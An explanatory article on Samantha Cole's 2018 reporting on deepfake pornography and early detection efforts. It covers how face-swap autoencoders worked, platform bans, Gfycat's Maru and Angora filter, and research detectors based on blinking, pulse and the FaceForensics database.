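# Samantha Cole's early reporting on deepfake detection, from Gfycat's filter onwards

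## How face-swap videos appeared and how websites first responded, December 2017 to February 2018

A deepfake is a video or image in which machine learning has put one person's likeness onto another's body or made someone appear to do or say something they never did. The word comes from the username of a Reddit member who began posting fake celebrity pornography in late 2017. In early 2018 the word meant a face swap, in which software replaced the face in an existing video (the source footage) with someone else's, frame by frame.

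Samantha Cole, an American journalist who wrote about sexuality and online culture for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, was the first to report on these videos in depth. In 2018 and 2019 she covered the tools that websites and researchers built to detect deepfakes, beginning with an automated filter at Gfycat, a site that hosted short looping clips. In 2023, after Vice filed for bankruptcy, she and three former Motherboard colleagues founded the journalist-owned outlet 404 Media.

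Cole recalled in Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies* that by December 2017 she and her editors had tracked down the Reddit user and published their article on him. MIT Technology Review (2020) credited her with warning about the technology just before it became widespread, though it put her discovery in 2018. The user had posted his videos to r/CelebFakes, a subreddit (a Reddit forum on one subject) whose members had for years shared Photoshopped images of celebrities' faces on porn performers' bodies. His fans then set up their own subreddit, r/deepfakes, though it isn't clear exactly when. Motherboard's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (Vice, 2018) says they did so in the weeks after he surfaced, while Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, dates the forum to 2 November 2017, before Cole's first article.

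### How a face swap worked

Before 2017 people mostly swapped faces by hand, in programs such as Photoshop. The Reddit user instead used a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches the examples its maker supplies. He never described the method in an academic paper. One of the clearest early explanations is in *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018), which describes the technique before presenting the researchers' own program for detecting it.

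The method uses an autoencoder, which is two neural networks joined end to end. The first, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers. The second, the decoder, approximately rebuilds the image from that list. During training, the program compares each rebuilt image with the original and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference. In the original software, each image was a face of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers, which the encoder reduced to 1,024.

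To swap faces, the maker needs one collection of pictures of the performer in the source footage (person 1) and another of the person whose face will go into the video (person 2). The maker trains an autoencoder on each collection. The two autoencoders share an encoder, E, but have separate decoders, D₁ and D₂. Because E is trained on both people, it tends to record what changes from picture to picture, such as lighting, head angle and expression. Each decoder learns the fixed features of its own person. After training, the maker passes a picture x of person 1 through E and then through D₂. The output, D₂(E(x)), is person 2's face with person 1's expression and lighting. The software also distorted the training faces at random, which, according to the survey *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), helped the network fit one person's identity onto faces of other shapes.

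Finally, the program finds the face in each frame of the source footage, lines it up, generates the replacement and blends it into the picture.

Pictures of person 2 were easy to find if that person was famous. Gizmodo's *The Purge of AI-Assisted Fake Porn Has Begun* reported that a swap required hundreds of images, which a maker could gather from the web with a free scraping tool. In *DeepFakes*, Korshunov and Marcel (2018) made swaps for a research database with a later variant of the same software. They used about 200 frames per person for a low-quality version and about 400 for a better one. At their sampling rates, either number amounts to less than a minute of video, although their subjects were facing the camera in a controlled setting. Training took about 4 hours for the low-quality model and 12 for the better one on a professional graphics processor. Afchar and colleagues estimated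 that a realistic result took several days with ordinary processors.

The maker also had to start again for every new pair of faces, which *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a limit of the original technique. Later methods could swap faces that were not in their training data. In early 2018, this limit made people with plenty of footage online easier targets, and most of the early videos showed celebrities.

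At first, using the software took some technical skill. In January 2018 another Reddit user, unconnected to the first, released FakeApp, a desktop program that ran the same process for people who couldn't program. The Next Web (2018) reported on 25 January that anyone who could install an application and feed it pictures could now use it. The community had about 15,000 members then, and less than two weeks later r/deepfakes had close to 90,000 subscribers, though press coverage surely accounts for some of that growth. Some makers were also moving from celebrities to classmates and former partners.

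### Why the results had visible flaws

Cole found the videos startlingly believable, while Jay Hathaway of the Daily Dot thought they were still easy to spot. His article *The desperate race to stop fake celebrity porn* mentions wobbling faces and glitchy eyes, and some clips carried a FakeApp watermark. Both reactions make sense because the software copied expression and lighting well, which is most of what a casual viewer notices, but was poor at detail.

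Some of the blur came from the encoder, which reduced 12,288 numbers to 1,024 and lost fine texture, leaving skin and eyes smooth. Keeping more numbers would have preserved more detail, but Afchar and colleagues explain that the encoder would then also pass along the shape of the original performer's face, and the result would begin to look like that performer again.

The network produced small faces of a fixed resolution, which the program then had to stretch and turn to fit the head in each frame. Li and Lyu (2018), in *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts*, found that this warping left distinctive traces that a detection program could learn to recognize. The swap could also fail outright when a hand or a strand of hair passed in front of the face. The frame might then show the original face, a large smear, or a doubled outline around the cheeks and jaw.

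In the winter of 2018, a careful viewer or a suitable program could look for these flaws, but none of them was permanent. Afchar and colleagues already thought that more advanced networks could easily avoid the failures with covered faces.

### The bans

In January, Motherboard followed its December article with a report on the community that had grown around the videos. By Cole's account, websites began to act less than a week later.

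The chat service Discord was the first to act, closing a user-created server called "deepfakes" on Friday 26 January under its policy against nonconsensual pornography. About 150 people had been logged in to the server that day. Business Insider's *Discord just shut down a chat group dedicated to sharing porn videos* shows that Discord acted because the outlet had just asked about the server. The server's own rules allowed only celebrities and public figures as targets and prohibited images of children.

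The next site to respond was Gfycat, the preferred host for many makers on Reddit, who uploaded clips there and posted the links in the forum. The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018) reported that those clips were disappearing by 31 January. Gfycat had no explicit rule on revenge pornography, so it used a clause in its terms of service that let it remove anything it found objectionable.

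Pornhub told Motherboard on 6 February that it considered deepfakes nonconsensual and would not allow them. Twitter banned them at almost the same time. It generally permitted pornography but had a rule against intimate images produced or distributed without the subject's consent, and Cole wrote in Vice's *Twitter Is the Latest Platform to Ban AI-Generated Porn* that deepfakes clearly fell under that rule. She had asked Twitter that day about an account with "deepfakes" in its name, and the account was gone within hours.

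Reddit took the longest to act. When Cole wrote about Twitter's decision, Reddit had left Motherboard's repeated questions unanswered for 12 days. Some members of r/deepfakes believed that the forum was safe because it stored only links to videos on other hosts, but Reddit closed it at about 1pm Eastern time on 7 February. The same day, Reddit published a separate rule on involuntary pornography, which Sophos News quoted as covering depictions "that have been faked". Reddit's earlier rule had covered nude images of a person taken or posted without that person's permission. It was unclear whether that included deepfakes because, as Gizmodo had pointed out, the naked body in a deepfake belongs to someone other than the person whose face is shown.

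Reddit also shut older forums for Photoshopped fakes, including r/CelebFakes. It left up r/FakeApp and other offshoots that didn't carry pornography. Motherboard reported that deepfake makers had by then set up new Discord channels and their own websites.

### What the bans rested on

The companies promised to act once they knew about such material or who had posted it, but left open how they would find out. Discord said it would act "whenever we identify" such material, Twitter would suspend accounts "we identify" as the original posters, and Pornhub would remove videos "as soon as we are made aware" of them.

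Websites mostly learned of face-swap videos because someone told them. Cole wrote in Vice's *AI-Moderators Fighting AI-Generated Porn Is the Harbinger of the Fake News Apocalypse* that Reddit, Discord, Twitter and Pornhub all described much the same approach, in which users would report videos or the site would watch for keywords. Pornhub told Hathaway that it blocked certain search words, relied on its community and moderators to flag videos, and used no AI. Discord and Twitter had each learned of the material from a reporter's question.

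Gfycat's removals looked more systematic. One user pointed out that even failed swaps that resembled nobody had vanished, along with clips of performers little known in the West, and guessed that staff had deleted everything linked from the forum. The guess is consistent with what a spokesperson told Cole at the time, that Gfycat was not technically "detecting" deepfakes. The company announced its automated filter a few weeks later.

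These methods worked best on people who made no effort to hide. A site can close a server or forum called "deepfakes" without examining any video. The makers of the tools weren't trying to evade detection either. FakeApp's creator told Hathaway that the program would never include techniques for getting past detection software, because passing off the videos as real was unethical. Enforcement was still patchy, even though conditions for it were about as good as they would ever be. In April, The Next Web's *Pornhub promised to ban ‘deepfakes’ videos. And it failed miserably* (2018) relayed a BuzzFeed finding that a search for "deepfake" on Pornhub easily turned up more than 70 deepfakes. The videos were labelled and Pornhub had said that it was blocking keywords, so the difficulty of detection was not to blame.

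Videos with innocent titles are harder to catch because a keyword search misses them. Viewers will report a video only if they suspect it is fake and object to it, and those who went looking for it may do neither. Moderators could often recognise a celebrity and infer that the video was fake, but Hathaway noted that they might have no such clue if the face belonged to a private person and the swap was good. A site that bans deepfakes but can't tell them from other videos has to leave such uploads up or remove genuine videos too.

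Ordinary face-recognition software could not solve the problem, because it identifies whose face is in a picture, and a deepfake is designed to make that face look like someone else's. Korshunov and Marcel tested two leading systems, which made almost no errors on untouched videos of 32 people. But one system accepted 86% of the better-quality swaps as the real person, and the other accepted 95%. The researchers had paired people who already looked somewhat alike, which may have raised these rates.

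A site needs a detector, a program that estimates whether a video has been manipulated. A detector becomes a filter when a platform uses it to block or flag uploads. A filter can also work by matching uploads against other files. It makes an error called a false positive when it flags a genuine video as fake, and a false negative when it passes a fake as genuine.

Suppose a site receives 10,000 clips in a day and 100 of them are deepfakes. Its filter correctly judges 90% of the real clips and 90% of the fakes, roughly the accuracy that Afchar and colleagues' networks achieved on single frames in 2018. The filter catches 90 deepfakes and misses 10 (false negatives). It also flags 990 of the 9,900 real clips (false positives), so 11 in 12 of the 1,080 clips it flags are real.

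The site can set the filter to flag a clip only when the detector's confidence is very high. The filter then flags fewer genuine clips but misses more deepfakes.

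## Gfycat's automated filter and Cole's test of it, 2018

Gfycat built its filter from two programs it already had, Maru and Angora. In December 2017, the month Cole first wrote about deepfakes, the company launched a group of machine-learning projects to improve its GIFs, as Takahashi reported in *Gfycat applies AI to the challenge of personalized animated GIFs* (2017). Takahashi listed three, all with cat names: Maru, Felix and Angora.

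Gfycat used Angora to sharpen blurry GIFs. People often cut GIFs from films and television shows, so a better copy is often available online. Grigonis explains in *Here's how A.I. is helping Gfycat get rid of those crummy pixelated GIFs* that the software took frames from an upload, searched the web for the source video, and replaced the poor frames with the exact matches from that video. Maru used face recognition to identify the people shown, checking their faces against a database of celebrity pictures. It then tagged the GIF so that other users could find it even if the uploader had added no tags.

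Gfycat's face recognition began as open-source software. The company's chief executive, Richard Rabbat, said in Digital Trends' *Facial recognition has a race problem* that it originally mislabelled Asian celebrities far more often than white ones. Gfycat modified the software heavily and retrained it to require much more certainty before naming anyone. By early 2018 the company had one program that was fairly good at telling similar-looking celebrities apart and another that could trace a clip to its origin.

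### How the filter worked

On 14 February 2018, Gfycat explained to WIRED how it would use these programs to detect deepfakes. In Vice, Cole went through the explanation and asked the company some questions of her own. She called the plan the most promising response so far, though she didn't think it solved the problem.

Maru examined the upload first. A face-recognition program typically converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and it is trained so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. A common measure of similarity between two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

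s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. To tag celebrities, a program needs only one threshold, above which it treats the two faces as the same person. Gfycat wanted Maru to do the harder job of flagging a face that looked somewhat like a celebrity but not quite right. That implies a second, higher threshold. The program would treat a face that scores above both thresholds as the celebrity, one below both as someone else, and one in between as suspicious.

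Hot Air's *The impending war over deepfakes* (2018) describes this check slightly differently, as comparing the faces in each frame of a GIF to find anomalies. The two descriptions would be consistent if Maru scored every frame separately and looked for frames where the likeness was weaker. That would have suited the fakes of early 2018, which often failed in particular frames. But Hot Air's description is a single second-hand sentence, so it is weak evidence of how Maru worked.

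If Maru's result was inconclusive, the filter could use source matching, which began with Angora searching for the original footage. The search has to ignore the face, since that is the part the maker changed. One way is to mask, or blank out, the face and search with what remains, such as the body, furniture and background. Once Angora had found a candidate, the filter compared the face in it with the face in the upload. If the two didn't match, the filter classified the upload as altered.

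According to Cole, the filter then rejected the clip, at least in theory. Gfycat gave Hathaway a fuller explanation that same month, saying the software only marked a clip as a likely fake. A human reviewer then decided whether the clip broke the site's terms of service, and Gfycat added the result to the training data to make the software more accurate.

The reviewer protected users against false positives, but this took staff time. Digital Trends put Gfycat's uploads at 15,000 GIFs a day, so if the filter had wrongly flagged even 1% of them, reviewers would have had to clear about 150 genuine clips every day. The software could learn from those corrections, but it had little chance to learn from the deepfakes it missed, because they reached a reviewer only if a user reported them.

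### Whose faces the filter could protect

The filter's capabilities depended on whether Maru could recognize the inserted face and whether Angora could find the source footage, which gives four possible cases.

| Inserted face | Source footage | Maru | Angora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity in the database | Findable online | Can flag a poor likeness | Can show that the face has changed |
| Celebrity in the database | Not findable | Can flag a poor likeness | No help |
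| Private person | Findable online | No help | Can show that the face has changed |
| Private person | Not findable | No help | No help |

Cole concluded in Vice that the tool was "exclusively useful for celebrities and public figures" and would do nothing about revenge porn of lesser-known people. Her example was a vindictive former partner who copies pictures from someone's private Facebook page. If no images or videos of the victim were public, she wrote, the algorithms would find nothing to compare and treat the fake as an original.

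This is right about Maru, which can't recognise someone who isn't in its database. It is less clearly right about Angora, which searches for the original footage rather than the added face. Hathaway observed that most of the footage in deepfakes came from professional porn videos. If a man put his former girlfriend's face into one of those videos, Angora could find the public original even if she had never appeared online. This is the third case in the table, and it covers much of what Cole was worried about.

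Whether the filter would have caught such a clip depends on when Gfycat ran the search. In the procedure Cole described, Gfycat ran Maru first, then Angora if Maru's result was uncertain. An unknown woman's face resembles nobody in a celebrity database. If Gfycat took the lack of a match to mean that the clip showed no celebrity, it would never have run Angora. If it treated an unknown face as an uncertain result, or ran the search on every pornographic upload, the private person would have had some protection. Cole's description fits either procedure. Her conclusion was too strong as a statement about source matching, but it may well have been true of the filter as Gfycat operated it.

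A Gfycat spokesperson told Cole that the company assumed people made deepfakes only "from popular or famous sources". She quoted this immediately after her point about public figures, where it reads as a concession, but "sources" is ambiguous. It could mean the people whose faces go into the videos, but the spokesperson went on to say that Gfycat considered a video the original source "when it comes from a trusted place", which refers to footage. If "sources" also meant footage, the company was assuming that the underlying video would be well known, and a private person's face on a well-known video would still fit that assumption.

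The rule about trusted places prevented two errors. If a deepfake has already spread to a dozen websites, Angora can find another copy of the fake when it searches for the source footage. The faces match, so the filter passes the upload as genuine. Angora can also find the deepfake when someone uploads a clip from the real video, and the filter then flags the real clip because the faces differ. But limiting the search to a list of trusted sites also means that footage from anywhere else doesn't count as an original. This would often exclude amateur videos, and it might exclude much pornography. Angora's earlier work had been on GIFs from popular films and shows, and it didn't need to search porn sites to do that well.

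Unlike a detector that looks for flaws, source matching can catch even a flawless face swap, because the face still differs from the one in the original. To get past it, a maker has to stop the program from finding the original or use footage that isn't online. Cole's comparison with YouTube is apt because YouTube's Content ID system also matches uploads to known videos, and for years people had got martial-arts fights and stand-up specials past it by cropping the picture and changing the soundtrack.

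Cole also asked about adversarial images, which have changes that are too small for a person to notice but make a neural network misclassify them. Researchers had made a turtle that an image-recognition program labelled a rifle. Gfycat conceded that this technique could probably fool "at least the Angora method with enough work". It hadn't seen anyone try it on the site, and it expected Maru to be more resistant if the technique ever left research laboratories. Gfycat gave no reason for that expectation in the reply that Vice printed. Maru's face recognition had started as open-source software, so an attacker could have practised on the public version, although Gfycat's retraining would have made the same attack less likely to work on Maru.

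### Whether face recognition notices a poor likeness

Maru's part in the filter depended on a face-recognition program scoring a deepfake noticeably lower than the real person. Korshunov and Marcel didn't test Gfycat's software, but in the face-recognition test they published in December 2018, two widely used networks, VGG and Facenet, mistook 86% and 95% of the better-quality swaps for the real person.

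The researchers picked 16 pairs of people from a public collection of short videos of 43 people. Each pair shared some prominent feature, such as a moustache or a hairstyle, and the researchers swapped their faces in both directions. With ten videos for each of the 32 people, this produced 320 swaps at low quality and 320 at higher quality. The low-quality model generated faces of 64 by 64 pixels, the same size as in the original deepfake software, and the higher-quality model generated faces of 128 by 128.

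Each recognition system then learned the faces of the 32 people from two genuine videos of each person. The researchers used the remaining eight videos of each person to set the threshold at the point where the system accepted the wrong person as often as it rejected the right one. The error rate at that point, known as the equal error rate, was 0.03% for VGG and zero for Facenet. They then tested the deepfakes at the same threshold. VGG accepted 88.75% of the low-quality swaps, and Facenet accepted 94.38%.

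Two details especially undermine Maru's premise. The cruder swaps did about as well as the better ones, so the software can accept a face that looks wrong to a person. This makes sense because engineers train recognition programs to ignore blur, lighting and odd angles, which are much of what makes a deepfake look wrong. Facenet also accepted more of the fakes than the other system did, even though it is more accurate on a standard test of face photographs. Two systems aren't enough to establish a rule, but Gfycat could not assume that making Maru better at recognising celebrities would make it better at detecting imitations of them.

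The experiment doesn't fully refute the premise. The threshold that Korshunov and Marcel used separates one person from another. Maru needed a stricter one to separate a person from a good copy of that person, and many of the swaps may have scored slightly lower than the genuine videos while still passing. But genuine clips vary too. The study's subjects sat in a controlled setting, whereas a GIF of an actress may be grainy, badly lit and shot from the side. A threshold strict enough to stop most deepfakes would probably also flag many real GIFs, along with people who resemble somebody famous.

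The same result is rather encouraging for Angora. Its last step compares the face in the upload with the face of the performer in the source footage, and the filter catches the fake if the two don't match. Software that matches a deepfake to the celebrity will usually not match it to the performer as well. This is an inference, because Korshunov and Marcel didn't measure how often their swaps still matched the original performer. But it suggests that Gfycat should have run Angora first, since Angora would have worked better as fakes improved, while the program that ran first depended on the fake being poor.

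### Cole's return to the site

Cole checked on the filter around the middle of 2018, about half a year after deepfakes had started to disappear from Gfycat. She reported in Vice's *Gfycat’s AI Solution for Fighting Deepfakes Isn’t Working* that some of the most popular celebrity deepfakes were still on the site, several of them at the same addresses. One of the earliest was gone or had moved to a different name. Cole thought these deepfakes should have been the easiest targets for Maru and Angora, since both the celebrities and the fakes were well known.

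The company replied that people had uploaded these clips before the ban and that it had somehow missed them. It did not run the filter on older material and instead relied on users to report deepfakes, as most other websites had been doing since the winter. The spokesperson described the older deepfakes as "few instances", but Gfycat could hardly have known how many there were without scanning for them.

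Gfycat said it was too expensive to check the more than 40 million items that predated the filter. The spokesperson put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars, adding, "We're still a startup", with a smiley face. If "hundreds of thousands" means anything from $200,000 to $1 million, checking each item would cost between half a cent and two and a half cents. At that rate, checking 15,000 new uploads a day would cost $75 to $375 a day, which helps explain why the company was willing to check new uploads but not the archive.

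A complete scan would have been a significant but not impossible expense for a young company. It would have taken between 2% and 10% of the $10 million that Gfycat had recently raised when Kokalitcheva wrote about it in *Data Sheet* (2016). Gfycat didn't need to scan everything, though, because deepfakes of this kind only began to circulate in late 2017, so almost nothing uploaded in earlier years could have been one. Anderson dates the founding of r/deepfakes to 2 November 2017, 104 days before the filter's announcement on 14 February. At 15,000 uploads a day, that is about 1.6 million items, which Gfycat could have scanned for roughly $8,000 to $39,000. The daily figure may not include every kind of upload, but even at three times that number the cost would have stayed below $120,000. Checking only pornographic clips would have reduced it further, and looking up the clips that had circulated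 on Reddit would have cost almost nothing.

The surviving clips are weak evidence of how accurate the filter was, because Gfycat had never run it on them. But although the company had announced a ban and a detection system, it removed some of the best-known examples only after a reporter sent it the links.

Cole also tested the live filter by uploading a new file of one of the same deepfakes. The site accepted it, and it was still up several hours later.

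A single upload can't establish the filter's error rate. A filter that caught 90% of deepfakes of this kind would still miss one upload in ten, while a filter that caught only 10% would miss nine in ten. Cole's result is therefore nine times as likely with the worse filter, which is a reason to suspect that Gfycat's filter was poor, though she may just have been unlucky. Her clip was a well-known fake of a celebrity, so it should have been among the easiest for the filter to catch, and missing it is stronger evidence of a poor filter than missing a fake of an obscure person would have been.

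Because a human reviewer made the final decision, the software may have flagged the clip within seconds and left it in a queue, which would explain the delay. Cole doesn't mention what happened to the clip after those first hours. Even so, the test shows that Gfycat was not reliably blocking deepfakes at upload, and several hours gave anyone ample time to download the clip and post it elsewhere.

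Cole's upload also points to a simpler measure, hash matching. When a site removes a file, it can store a digital fingerprint of it, known as a hash, and reject later uploads with the same fingerprint without judging whether they are fake. Gfycat had apparently just removed a copy of the clip that Cole uploaded, so either it kept no list of hashes or her file differed enough from the removed copy to get past it. Re-encoding a video completely changes a simple hash, but more tolerant hashes survive small edits.

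Cole conceded that the filter might just need more time to improve. Snap, which later owned Gfycat, shut the service down on 1 September 2023, after a notice warned users that all their content would be deleted, according to Engadget's *Gfycat is shutting down on September 1st* (2023).

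## Research detectors and Cole's case against a technical fix, 2018

Gfycat's filter had to recognise either the face or the footage. Researchers were also working on detectors that could judge a video without recognising either. Cole listed three in her mid-2018 article about Gfycat. One looked for unnatural blinking, another for the tiny changes in skin colour that a heartbeat causes, and the third used a large database of forgeries. She wrote in Vice that she "wouldn't be surprised" if new ways of making and hiding deepfakes eventually foiled them all.

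The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, funded much of this work. Its Media Forensics programme sponsored the blinking research, and the agency also supported the database. DARPA's Turek told GovCIO Media, in *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI*, that the programme might eventually let internet platforms filter and flag manipulated media automatically and at scale. Futurism put DARPA's spending on anti-deepfake technology in the tens of millions of dollars. DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (March 2024) announced that tools from a later programme, Semantic Forensics, were ready for industry. Its *Furthering Deepfake Defenses* (2025) announced an agreement with an outside institute to continue the research.

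### Blinking

Three researchers at the University at Albany, in New York, developed the blink detector. People at rest blink about 17 times a minute, and each blink lasts between a tenth and four-tenths of a second. *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) estimates that a photograph has about a 7.5% chance of catching someone mid-blink. The share is much lower online because people rarely publish those photographs. A face-swap network trained on online pictures has few examples of the person with closed eyes, so the faces it generates seldom blink.

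The researchers' program finds the face in each frame, rotates and scales it so the eyes stay in the same place, and cuts out each eye. One neural network converts the cut-out into a list of features. A second network, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, estimates the probability that the eye is closed. The memory helps when an eye is small or blurred, since an eye that has just blinked will probably stay open for the next few frames.

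The researchers trained the full program on 40 genuine videos of about 30 seconds each and tested it on 10 more. It scored 0.99 for AUC, a common measure of detectors. AUC is the probability that a program scores a random example of what it is meant to detect higher than a random example of anything else, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But this program was meant to detect closed eyes, so the 0.99 doesn't measure how well it caught deepfakes. The researchers also made 49 deepfakes, but the paper gives no AUC for them. Lyu's *Detecting 'Deepfake' Videos in the Blink of an Eye* gives a detection rate of over 95% but no false-positive rate, and it's unclear whether the figure refers to deepfakes or to blinks.

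Even a perfect blink counter would be unreliable on short clips. If blinks came at random 17 times a minute, the chance of seeing none in *t* seconds would be e^(−0.283*t*). For a six-second clip, the length of the example in the paper, that is 18%. Real blinks may be more regular, which would lower the figure. But people blink only about 4.5 times a minute while reading, as politicians on screen often are, which would raise it to 64%. A site like Gfycat, which hosted short loops, could not have treated a missing blink as proof that a video was fake.

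In June, the University at Albany's *Exposing Fake Videos* (2018) conceded that a sophisticated forger could produce realistic blinks, and Lyu called blink detection "not a permanent solution". Forgers could supply the missing closed eyes by training on video instead of photographs. The paper estimated that 400 frames of ordinary video would include about 30 with closed eyes. The Daily American soon reported that the test was "already falling behind".

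### Pulse

Each heartbeat sends blood through the face, changing the skin's colour too slightly for people to see but enough for a camera to record. In August 2017, months before Cole found the first deepfakes, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used this to check videos for a pulse. According to Defense One's *AI Will Make Fake News Video — and Fight It As Well* (2017), their program amplified the colour changes around 68 points on the face and measured a heart rate in different regions. The rates roughly agreed in a genuine video but varied widely in a fake. The article gives no accuracy figure. FakeCatcher, a later pulse detector that Binghamton University developed with Intel, had a reported accuracy above 90%.

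These detectors were based on the assumption that a deepfake would lose the pulse. Peter Eisert of the Humboldt University of Berlin and his colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *Frontiers in Imaging*. Dijkstra (2025), in *Deepfakes now come with a realistic heartbeat, making them harder to unmask*, describes how they filmed people while recording their heartbeats with an electrocardiogram. Their program read the pulse from the genuine videos to within two or three beats per minute. When they swapped faces between the videos, the program detected a realistic pulse in the deepfakes too, although nobody had added one.

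The pulse came from the person in the source footage, because the encoder passes along slight reddening of the skin as well as changes of expression. The researchers made most of their fakes with one encoder and two decoders, the same basic design as the Reddit user's software, so they needed no new technique.

Eisert's group proposed tracking how blood moves across the face instead, because the deepfakes didn't reproduce that realistically. A first trial reached an AUC of 0.874. The proposal resembles Carnegie Mellon's 2017 work, which compared regions of the face. In *Another Move in the Deepfake Creation/Detection Arms Race* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that AI models would start mimicking this cue too. Eisert told BBC Science Focus that being overtaken was probably "the fate of all deepfake detectors".

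Research from 2026 raises a more basic doubt about whether the pulse detectors had been measuring a pulse at all. In *PulseGuard*, Harraq and Aldwairi (2026) retested an older pulse detector that had an AUC of 0.999 on early face swaps. Its AUC fell to 0.576 on newer talking-face videos, which animate a single photograph to match a sound recording. Those videos should have been the easiest for it to detect, because they have no source footage from which to inherit a pulse.

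In a follow-up, Harraq (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, used a standard formula for extracting a pulse from colour. It takes the average red, green and blue values (R, G and B) in each frame, divides each by its average over the clip, and combines them:

X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

pulse signal = X − αY, where α = σ(X) / σ(Y)

Here σ is the standard deviation over the clip. The subtraction is meant to cancel changes in lighting and movement. A small network that used this signal separated real videos from talking-face fakes with an AUC of 0.998. It did just as well when the signal came from the background, which has no pulse. Adding an artificial heartbeat to the fakes only raised the share that passed as real from 2.0% to 2.5%.

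Harraq concluded that the network was detecting flicker between frames, along with signs of which collection a video came from. The network classified over 99% of the genuine videos in another collection as fake. It shares its design with published pulse detectors but isn't one of them, so the result doesn't prove that they all have the same flaw. But it does mean that a high score on one collection is poor evidence that a detector works for the reason its makers give.

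### The FaceForensics database

In the database approach, researchers train a neural network on many real and forged faces, and it learns the differences between them without anyone having to choose a cue. Justus Thies of the Technical University of Munich was one of the researchers behind this work. He had also developed Face2Face, a program that transfers one person's expressions onto another person's face in a video. In February 2018, he told Cole that Face2Face left digital traces and that he was working on algorithms to find them.

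*FaceForensics* (2018) followed in March, with over 500,000 frames from 1,004 YouTube videos. All the forgeries were made with Face2Face, which changed a person's expression but not their identity. Cole listed the database among the methods for tracking down deepfakes, but it didn't yet contain any face swaps.

The best detector was XceptionNet, a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs. The researchers retrained it on ten frames from each of 704 real and 704 forged videos, then tested it on frames from 150 more of each. It was right 99.93% of the time on uncompressed video, 98.13% with light compression and 87.81% with strong compression. An older method, which used hand-chosen statistics, fell from 99.40% to 58.16% over the same range. Compression removes the fine detail that contains many traces of forgery, and social networks routinely compress uploads, so the lower figures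 are more relevant to a platform.

The researchers also tried to improve the forgeries by training an autoencoder to bring Face2Face's output closer to the original footage. They then retrained XceptionNet on the refined fakes. The table shows the percentage of frames that the network and 14 computer-science students classified correctly. The images were smaller than in the main test.

| | Uncompressed | Light compression | Strong compression |
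|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, original fakes | 99.42 | 96.17 | 84.56 |
| XceptionNet, refined fakes | 99.23 | 96.07 | 80.97 |
| Students, original fakes | 68.71 | 62.00 | 50.00 |
| Students, refined fakes | 60.57 | 51.29 | 48.93 |

The refined fakes were harder for people to spot but barely harder for XceptionNet, so a fake that looks better doesn't necessarily contain fewer detectable traces. But the researchers had trained the autoencoder to improve the picture, not to fool XceptionNet, and had trained XceptionNet on plenty of refined fakes. A platform facing a new kind of fake would have few examples to train on at first.

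In January 2019, *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) added deepfakes and another type of face swap. A network classified each frame as real or as the product of one of the three forgery methods, and was right 97.33% of the time with light compression and 86.69% with strong compression. These tests used the same forgery methods as the training data, so they didn't measure generalisation, which is how well a detector works on kinds of fakes absent from its training data. The database remained a benchmark after the original software fell out of use, and Harraq was still using it in 2026.

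### The August essay

Cole made her broader case in *There Is No Tech Solution to Deepfakes*, which Motherboard (2018) published that August. She thought the press had become preoccupied with the idea of a fake presidential video starting a nuclear war, and that this drew attention away from the harm deepfakes were already doing. She called DARPA's technical solutions "bandages at best". The essay makes two independent arguments.

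One of Cole's arguments was that each new detection method shows deepfake makers what to fix. Her examples were blinking and Gfycat's failure to keep deepfakes off its site. She compared this to what happens with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Bots learn to solve the puzzles, websites make them harder, and the bots improve again. She wrote that deepfake algorithms and detectors would "by design" remain in the same cat-and-mouse game.

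Cole also argued that detection misses most of the harm. A detector can't show whether a person consented to a video, make platforms deal properly with revenge porn, or explain why the makers felt entitled to use women's images. Proof that a video was fake also wouldn't persuade viewers who wanted to believe it. Cole cited a video in which a conservative outlet used ordinary editing to make a congressional candidate look foolish in an interview. More than a million people watched it.

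Cole wrote that people should keep looking for technical solutions while recognising their limits, and that the public needed to learn when to trust what it sees.

### Whether detectors teach makers what to fix

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. The two train against each other, so the generator automatically learns to remove whatever reveals its images as fake. Science Friday's *The reality distorting tools of the future*, on which Cole and Lyu appeared, described GANs as a game of cat and mouse between two AIs.

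The face-swap software of early 2018 didn't work like that. Rössler and colleagues explain that its autoencoders trained only to reconstruct pictures of the two people, without using a detector. The confusion was common, and even Li and colleagues called the software a GAN in their blinking paper. A GAN wouldn't automatically learn to evade a website's filter either, because it trains against its own discriminator.

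In 2018, defeating a detector required someone to learn about it, work out how to beat it and care enough to do so. Lyu tried to slow forgers down by keeping his next method secret for a while, telling MIT Technology Review that his team had "a little advantage over the forgers". Such secrecy is difficult for academics because they eventually publish. Forgers can also use public databases, and *FaceForensics* acknowledged that its data could help people build better ways of hiding forgeries.

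There was some reason to doubt that deepfake makers would try to evade detection. FakeApp's creator had promised not to help users do so. Hathaway argued that a pornographic deepfake only has to be half convincing, because its viewers already know it's fake. He added that a perfect fake might be harder to defend in court as parody. But an uploader who wants to keep a clip on a popular site has a reason to beat its filter, even if viewers know the clip is fake. Beating a filter doesn't always require machine learning. Cole had pointed out in Vice that when Facebook began detecting still images posted as videos, meme pages got around it by laying transparent arrows over the images.

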